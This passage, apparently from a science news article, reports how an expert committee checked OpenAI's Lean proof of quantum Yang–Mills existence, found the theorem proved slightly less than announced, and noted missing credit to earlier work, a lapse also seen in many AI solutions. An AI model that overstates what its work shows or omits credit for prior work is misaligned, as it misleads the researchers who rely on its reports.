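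A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Three weeks later, they reported that OpenAI's original theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

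A proof checker can't catch this kind of error. The Lean proof was valid, and only people who knew the physics could tell that it proved slightly less than announced. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a failing that First Proof's referees also saw in many AI solutions.

The committee kept the proof private while it worked, and other researchers objected that they could not examine it. The members still think a short delay is useful, but they accepted that the physics community should decide on such a rule. On November 25 they released all their remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems they knew about.
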